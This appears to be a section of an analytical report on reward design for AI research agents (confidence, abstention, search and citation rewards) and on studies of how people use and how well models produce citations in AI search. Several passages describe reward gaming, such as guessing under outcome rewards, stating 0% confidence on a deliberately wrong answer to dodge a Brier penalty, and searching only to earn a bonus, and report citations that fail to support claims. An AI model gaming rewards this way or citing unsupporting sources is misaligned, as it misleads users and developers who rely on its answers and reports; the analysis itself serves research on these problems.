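None of these rewards includes the model's confidence. An outcome reward gives zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so guessing can only raise the model's reward. GPT-4o's results in an experiment by Kumaran and colleagues can illustrate the effect. The option to abstain reduced its right answers from 63.7% to 30.0% and its wrong answers from 36.3% to 13.4%.

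Suppose a right answer earns one point, abstaining earns nothing and a wrong answer loses t points. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering earns p − (1 − p)t on average, so it should answer when p is above t/(1 + t).

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Confidence needed to answer | Points per 100 questions if GPT-4o always answers | Points per 100 questions with its abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
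| 0 | 0% | 63.7 | 30.0 |
| 1 | 50% | 27.4 | 16.6 |
| 2 | 67% | −8.9 | 3.2 |

With no penalty for wrong answers, training would push GPT-4o to stop abstaining. The penalty must be above about 1.5 points for GPT-4o's actual abstentions to score better than always answering. The ordering agent should ask the buyer whenever its chance of error is above 5%, which corresponds to a penalty of 19 points. A penalty in training might work better than a threshold written in the prompt, which GPT-4o and Gemma didn't follow reliably.

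Training a model to state an accurate percentage requires a different reward. A common choice is the Brier score, a measure devised for weather forecasts, which penalises the squared difference between the stated confidence and the result. The result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose the agent has a 70% chance of being right about the delivery term:

| Stated confidence | Average penalty |
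|---|---|
| 100% | 0.7 × 0² + 0.3 × 1² = 0.30 |
| 90% | 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 |
| 50% | 0.7 × 0.5² + 0.3 × 0.5² = 0.25 |

The penalty is smallest on average when the agent states its true chance of being right. But if this were the only reward, the agent could avoid any penalty by giving an answer sure to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. Adding one point for a right answer removes the advantage of doing this. An agent that has a 70% chance of being right and reports 70% confidence then earns 0.70 − 0.21 = 0.49 on average, while one that gives a wrong answer with 0% confidence earns zero.

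An agent's forecast should cover the whole task. In Lin and colleagues' household tasks, Llama-3.1-8B's forecasts late in a run were on average 83.2 percentage points too high. A Brier penalty based on whether the task succeeded would have averaged at least 0.832², or about 0.69, per late forecast. Training with that penalty would strongly favour lower forecasts, though lower forecasts alone wouldn't identify which runs were failing.

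### Rewards for searching

A reward can also affect when an agent uses its tools. DR Tulu's training included a search reward that rose with the number of searches and reached its maximum at three, whether or not the model needed them. This can be useful early in training, because training can't reinforce useful searches if the model never searches. But the reward doesn't teach the model to search when it is unsure.

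To show the difference, the table uses the earlier example of an agent that can answer delivery questions from its notes or search the company's files. It lists the behaviour that would earn the most under each of three rewards on the same 100 invented questions.

| Reward | When the agent searches | Right answers | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for a right answer | Confidence below 0.9 | 92 | 60 |
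| The same, plus 0.10 for searching | Always | 90 | 100 |
| The same, minus 0.20 for searching | Confidence below 0.7 | 89 | 30 |

The bonus makes the agent search even when its notes are more reliable than the files, while the charge makes it save searches for the questions where they help most. With either the charge or the plain reward for right answers, the agent can learn the best behaviour only if its confidence separates easy questions from hard ones.

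In CaRR, a search raises the agent's score only if it leads to the right answer or to support for a fact the agent hadn't yet established. This comes closer to rewarding searches prompted by doubt than a direct reward for searching would, although CaRR's reward never measures the agent's confidence.

### From small models to frontier agents

These experiments used open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, and the most capable agents may gain less. The results are only weak evidence of how the gains change with model size. Across four question sets, CaRR beat outcome training by an average of 8.0 points for the 4-billion-parameter model and 6.0 points for the larger one. But the passage reward in LongRLVR helped the 14-billion-parameter model on RULER-QA more than it helped the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models.

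If the vanishing-gradient argument is right, task length matters as well as model strength. A strong model that lists each needed passage 90% of the time would have the other three passages in the order-date example 73% of the time, so an answer-only reward should teach it well enough. On a task that needs thirty passages, it would have the other 29 only about 5% of the time. Evidence rewards might therefore help frontier agents mainly on much longer tasks.

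Citations aren't necessary for good search. Tongyi DeepResearch, another 30-billion-parameter agent, scored 43.4% on BrowseComp in the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, far above CaRR's 24.8%. Its developers trained it on proprietary data, and according to Shao and colleagues it produces no citations. Better data can evidently matter more than a citation reward, although the two could work together.

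The 5.9-point difference between CaRR and outcome training on BrowseComp is a rough estimate of A, the agent's gain, for one kind of task. None of these experiments measured H, the human's gain, because nobody used the citations to make a decision. The better-supported citations might also help a buyer, but we don't know whether they would help her more or less than they help the agent.

### Keeping the gain without the citations

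If software removes the citations from a finished answer, the agent keeps the whole gain from training. Having the model stop writing citations, to save computation, is less certain to work. An agent trained with CaRR would probably keep most of the benefit, because it searches before it writes the final response. But a model trained with LongRLVR lists its passages before it answers, and may use that list to reach the answer.

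A direct test would give the same trained agent 200 hinge orders under each of three conditions. The agent would write citations and keep them, write them and have software remove them before the next step, or write none. If it filled the same number of orders correctly in all three, the training would have left a lasting habit of finding evidence. If it did worse only when it wrote no citations, writing them would still be helping it fill orders correctly.

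DR Tulu's research scores kept rising after the citation reward ended, but its citations slowly got worse. A developer who cares only about completed orders would have little reason to pay for thousands of extra calls to a judge to reverse that decline, while the buyer who audits those orders would have good reason to want better citations. The later part of citation training may therefore favour people, even if the early part mostly makes agents better at research.

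## Observations of deployed products and their users

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has described a research product whose agents finish their work before the reader's citations exist. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) gives the steps:

1. A lead agent plans the research and saves its plan in a separate memory, because the software cuts the agent's input short once it passes 200,000 tokens.
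2. The lead agent creates several subagents. Each one searches for part of the answer, judges what it finds and sends its findings back.
3. The lead agent combines the findings and decides whether it needs more subagents.
4. Once the lead agent has enough, the system leaves this research loop and passes everything to a separate CitationAgent. This agent goes through the documents and the report to find where each citation belongs.
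5. The user receives the report with its citations.

If Anthropic removed the fourth step, which adds the citations, the agents would do the same research with slightly less computation, but readers would have to find the sources themselves. This suggests that the final citations serve the reader. The CitationAgent searches documents that the agents collected, so they had access to any page it cites, though the statement may have come from a different page.

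Agents may also benefit from information about sources. Human testers noticed that early versions of Anthropic's agents chose content farms, which publish pages designed to rank high in search results, over academic papers and personal blogs. Anthropic added advice on source quality to the prompts, which helped. The company also recommends that subagents store long results in files and pass the lead agent short references to them, so that details don't get lost in retelling. These references work much like citations, except that another agent follows them.

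Citations can also influence the agents through their developers. Anthropic used a judge model to grade reports on several criteria, including whether cited sources matched the claims and whether the agents preferred primary sources. If developers keep the prompts that score well, citation accuracy affects how later versions search, even though no agent reads the finished citations. Anthropic reports no comparison with agents developed without the citation criterion, so the size of the effect is unknown.

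The company found that three factors explained 95% of the variation in performance on BrowseComp. The number of tokens used alone explained 80%, and the other two factors were the number of tool calls and the choice of model. Citations aren't among them, but a component that works the same way in every run can't explain differences between runs.

Many other products have the model write citations as part of the answer, so one citation may help it write the next sentence. Tongyi DeepResearch, a strong search agent, does not write citations.

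### How often people open the sources

People who see Google's AI summaries hardly ever open the cited pages, according to Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025). Pew analysed 68,879 Google searches by 900 American adults in March 2025, and 12,593 of those searches produced a summary. People clicked a link in the summary on 1% of their visits to results pages with a summary, although 88% of the summaries cited at least three sources.

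Pew may have missed some clicks. It repeated the searches in April to collect the summaries, which could have changed by then, and it recorded only the first three links in each. But if a page appeared in both the summary and the ordinary results, Pew counted any click on it as a click on the summary. Even if the method missed two of every three clicks, the true rate would be only 3%.

The other 97% or 99% weren't necessarily careless. Someone who looks up a film's running time loses almost nothing if the answer is wrong, so under the earlier rule, checking isn't worth the effort. The buyer has much more to lose from a wrong delivery date.

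These figures from late 2026 come from data Google now gives website owners on how often people click through from its AI features. Search Engine Journal's *Google AI CTR Was Less Than Half Of Web CTR* reports that search consultant Nati Elimelech found a click rate of 2.7% for the AI features and 7.1% for web search overall across ten sites in the 30 days ending on 28 November. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Mode & AI Overview Click Through Rates Aren't All Bad* gives an average AI click rate of 0.15% for another group of about ten sites, with individual sites ranging from 0.09% to 4.74%. One site accounted for 92.8% of that group's impressions.

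An impression is roughly one appearance of a site's link, whereas Pew counted visits to a results page. If 100 summaries each show five links and people click once in total, the click rate is 1% by Pew's method and 0.2% by impressions. The 0.15% figure could therefore be consistent with Pew's, and 2.7% would be well above it. Neither group of sites is a random sample, and Google's data combines its summaries with AI Mode, its conversational search.

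Lily Ray, another search specialist, looked at over 30 sites and found the highest click rates on pages where people had something to do, such as enter a giveaway, log in or download a template. Definitions, pages with a single fact and product specifications had some of the lowest. Someone opening a specification might be checking an answer, unlike someone logging in, so people could be checking answers even less often than the click rates suggest.

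Clicking through to sources appears more common in surveys. Search Engine Journal's *AI Overview Click Data Reveals Unexpected User Behavior Patterns For Marketers* reports a survey by the research firm GWI in which 50% of daily AI search users clicked through to cited sources, compared with 14% of the least frequent users. These percentages count people rather than answers, so someone who reads 50 AI answers a week and opens only one source could be among the 50%.

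Click counts can also miss readers who check a source without opening it. Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* mentions new previews of linked websites, which the company added to encourage people to click, but a reader who finds enough in the preview won't click.

People doing research seem to use citations more. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026), from the Allen Institute for AI, analyses over 200,000 queries to two tools for finding and asking about scientific papers. Users returned to earlier answers and their cited evidence, and engaged more deeply with citations as they gained experience. The earlier arithmetic predicted the opposite for the buyer, who had less reason to check as right answers accumulated. But researchers often need the paper itself, so they may open it for reasons other than checking.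 People who disliked the citations may also have quit before they became experienced.

Venkit, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Search Engines in the AI Era*, watched 21 experts use AI search. All of them used Google, and seven each used Perplexity, Bing Copilot and YouChat. They asked technical questions from their own fields and questions about public debates, and described their thoughts as they worked. On average, participants hovered over about two sources with the AI products and about 12 with Google, and clicked about one with the AI products and about four with Google. The comparison exaggerates how much less people check sources when using AI products, because Google showed more links and people often had to open one to get an answer. The researchers also encouraged participants to follow links, so even one click may be more than people usually make.

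Participants checked more sources when a question went against their own opinion, for example if someone who thought zoos should exist had to ask why they shouldn't. They clicked an average of 1.72 sources on these questions, compared with 0.48 on questions that matched their view. People may therefore be least likely to check wrong answers they agree with.

### What the links lead to

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested citations from 14 models on 130 research questions. They ran all the models in their own research agent, which wrote citations as part of its reports, so the results are better evidence about the models than about ChatGPT or any other finished product. Software matched sentences to citations, fetched the cited pages and tested whether each link worked. A judge model then decided whether each page was on topic and whether it supported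 the specific facts in the sentence.

| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

The citations did best on the checks that are easiest for a reader to make. The buyer can see in seconds that a link opens and leads to a hinge contract, but she has to read the clause to learn that it gives fifteen days. With most of these models, a reader who only glanced at the page would often have misplaced confidence.

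The last column measures whether the cited pages supported the agents' sentences, not whether the sentences were true. A sentence failed if the page contradicted it, didn't mention it or left the judge uncertain, so a true statement with the wrong source failed too. The software also applied each citation to the uncited sentences before it in the same passage. If an agent wrote three sentences and put a link after the last, a page that supported only that last sentence would produce two failures. The researchers calibrated the judge by reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions, a small sample for a test with thousands of citations.

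Onweller and colleagues also varied how many tool calls an agent could make. With GPT-5.4, the share of supported sentences fell from 78.6% at two calls to 45.9% at ten and 16.7% at 150. With Claude Opus 4.6, the corresponding shares were 80.0%, 74.4% and 57.9%. The average fall between two and 150 calls was 42 percentage points, while the share of relevant pages never dropped below 92%. Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload. Longer research might also lead an agent to make more detailed claims, which are harder for a single page to support. Some samples may be small, since the Opus figures at 50 calls would fit a set of 49 citations.

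Anthropic's analysis found that agents that used more tokens generally did better on BrowseComp. Together with this result, that suggests more searching may help an agent find answers while making its citations less useful to readers. However, the two findings come from different models and systems, and Onweller and colleagues graded the citations but not the answers. A single experiment that measured both at each search depth would show whether this tradeoff exists.

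The experts in Venkit and colleagues' study examined live products, and all 21 reported citations that didn't support the statements they were attached to. Eighteen also complained about claims with no citation. These are counts of people who met a problem, not measures of how common it was. If each participant had examined 30 citations and only one in ten citations was wrong, about 96% of participants would have found at least one bad citation, and there would be a 40% chance that all 21 did. The products have also changed since the study.

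One participant recognised a statement as true from her own knowledge but couldn't find it in the cited source. A newcomer who opened that source couldn't have told whether the statement was right. Another participant admitted that they didn't usually check: "I'll just see that there is a source."

A displayed list of sources can include some that the answer doesn't cite and omit others that the system retrieved. Perplexity showed five sources per answer in the study but cited an average of 2.58. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) warns that displayed citations aren't a complete record of what a system retrieved, and cites earlier research that distinguishes the pages a system visited from those it cited.

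Even a correct citation can lead to a poor source. For *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Allaham and Diakopoulos put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The products cited about seven to 15 sources per answer on average. A detector classed about 16% of the unique sources as AI-generated, according to the summary in *User First Intelligence* (2026). Detectors make mistakes, and an AI-written page can be accurate. But if an answer repeats another model's error from a cited page, a reader who carefully compares the two will find that they agree.

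### Execution logs

The buyer may see a few links, but the software that runs an agent can record much more. Wang and colleagues list instructions, search queries, retrieved documents, tool calls and their results, changes to memory, messages between agents, and actions. Developers can use these records to find faults, auditors to reconstruct what happened, and software to recover from failures or enforce rules like the one on delivery addresses.

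Anthropic reports that users complained its research agents missed obvious information, but developers couldn't tell whether the agents had written bad queries, chosen poor sources or run into broken tools. Recording the steps of live runs let them find the causes. To protect users' privacy, the company also monitors patterns in agents' decisions but not the contents of individual conversations. Such monitoring could reveal that an ordering agent often repeats the same search, without recording anything that would help the buyer check a delivery date.

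The table shows what four users of a record might need after a hinge order.

| User | Question | Useful record |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Does the contract give ten working days? | Clause 7 and the contract's date |
| Developer | Why did the agent find an old contract? | Search query, results and tool errors |
| Auditor | Did the order follow company rules? | Inputs, approvals and actions, protected from later changes |
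| Agent restarting after a crash | Did the order go through? | Last completed step and the supplier's confirmation |

An agent can gain a lot from a record of the steps it has completed. Suppose an order takes 20 steps and each attempted step has a 5% chance of crashing. If every crash forces the agent to start again, it needs about 36 attempted steps on average to finish the order ((0.95⁻²⁰ − 1) / 0.05). If it can resume from the last completed step, it needs about 21 (20 / 0.95). Anthropic built its system to resume this way because restarts are expensive and frustrate users. It also found that telling an agent when a tool is failing and letting it adapt worked surprisingly well.

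Resuming from a checkpoint doesn't correct a mistake that nobody has noticed. If the agent had already saved "five working days" from the trade forum email, the checkpoint would restore the wrong term. Once somebody discovered the error, a record of sources could help the agent find every order that used the email, cancel those that the supplier hadn't started and recalculate the dates. The agent would be using provenance to repair its work, even if it had ignored the source when it placed the orders.

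Most logs are less suited to checking claims, because a log alone can't show that a source influenced a claim or supports it. A record of each step may be enough for a developer, but a buyer needs a record that connects a specific claim to a specific passage.

An outside auditor also has to trust whoever keeps the log. Wang and colleagues found that descriptions of the logging systems they reviewed didn't mention protections such as digital signatures or ways to detect later changes. One common protection stores a short fingerprint of each entry in the next. If someone alters Tuesday's order, the fingerprints no longer match unless the vendor recalculates them all. An auditor who has kept a copy of a later fingerprint can detect that too. The survey covers 71 works found by following citations from 15 starting points, so it doesn't establish that commercial products lack this protection.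 The buyer who reads the contract herself has little need for it, because she can compare the order with the original.

### What a comparison group adds

Pew found that people clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of visits to pages with an AI summary and 15% of visits to those without one. The summaries might have caused the difference, but they appeared more often for questions and long searches, which may lead to fewer clicks anyway.

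Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, ran a randomized experiment with 1,065 Americans who installed a browser extension. For some participants, the extension hid Google's summaries and moved the other results up to fill the space. On searches that would normally produce a summary, people made 0.61 clicks on ordinary results per search without the summary and 0.38 with it, a reduction of 38%. On other searches the two groups behaved alike, which makes it much more likely that the summaries caused the difference. Participants without summaries were just as satisfied with their searches.

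A revised version of the paper reports the reduction as 39.8%. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren't Lower Quality*, the researchers later switched the groups and people's behaviour reversed. The extra visits people made when they saw no summaries lasted about as long as the others, so people weren't just opening pages and leaving at once.

This experiment tests the whole summary, so it can't separate the effect of the citations from that of the text. A similar extension could hide only the links. Even then, clicks wouldn't show whether people made better decisions. Researchers could measure that more easily at the factory, where an order is either right or wrong.

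The factory's own logs could mislead them, however. Suppose the company records whether a buyer opened the contract for each of 1,000 orders, with these invented results:

| Orders | Right when the buyer opened the contract | Right when the buyer didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult | 220 of 250 (88%) | 40 of 50 (80%) |
| Easy | 49 of 50 (98%) | 624 of 650 (96%) |
| All | 269 of 300 (90%) | 664 of 700 (95%) |

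Orders are more likely to come out right when the buyer opens the linked contract, whether the order is difficult or easy. Across all orders, though, those where the buyer opened the contract come out worse, because buyers mostly open it for difficult orders. If the log doesn't record difficulty, a manager could conclude that the links do harm and remove them. Separating the orders by difficulty would correct this, but the comparison could still mislead, because careful buyers might open more contracts and also make fewer mistakes for other reasons. The company could avoid both problems by hiding the links on a random half of the orders and comparing how many came out right in each half.
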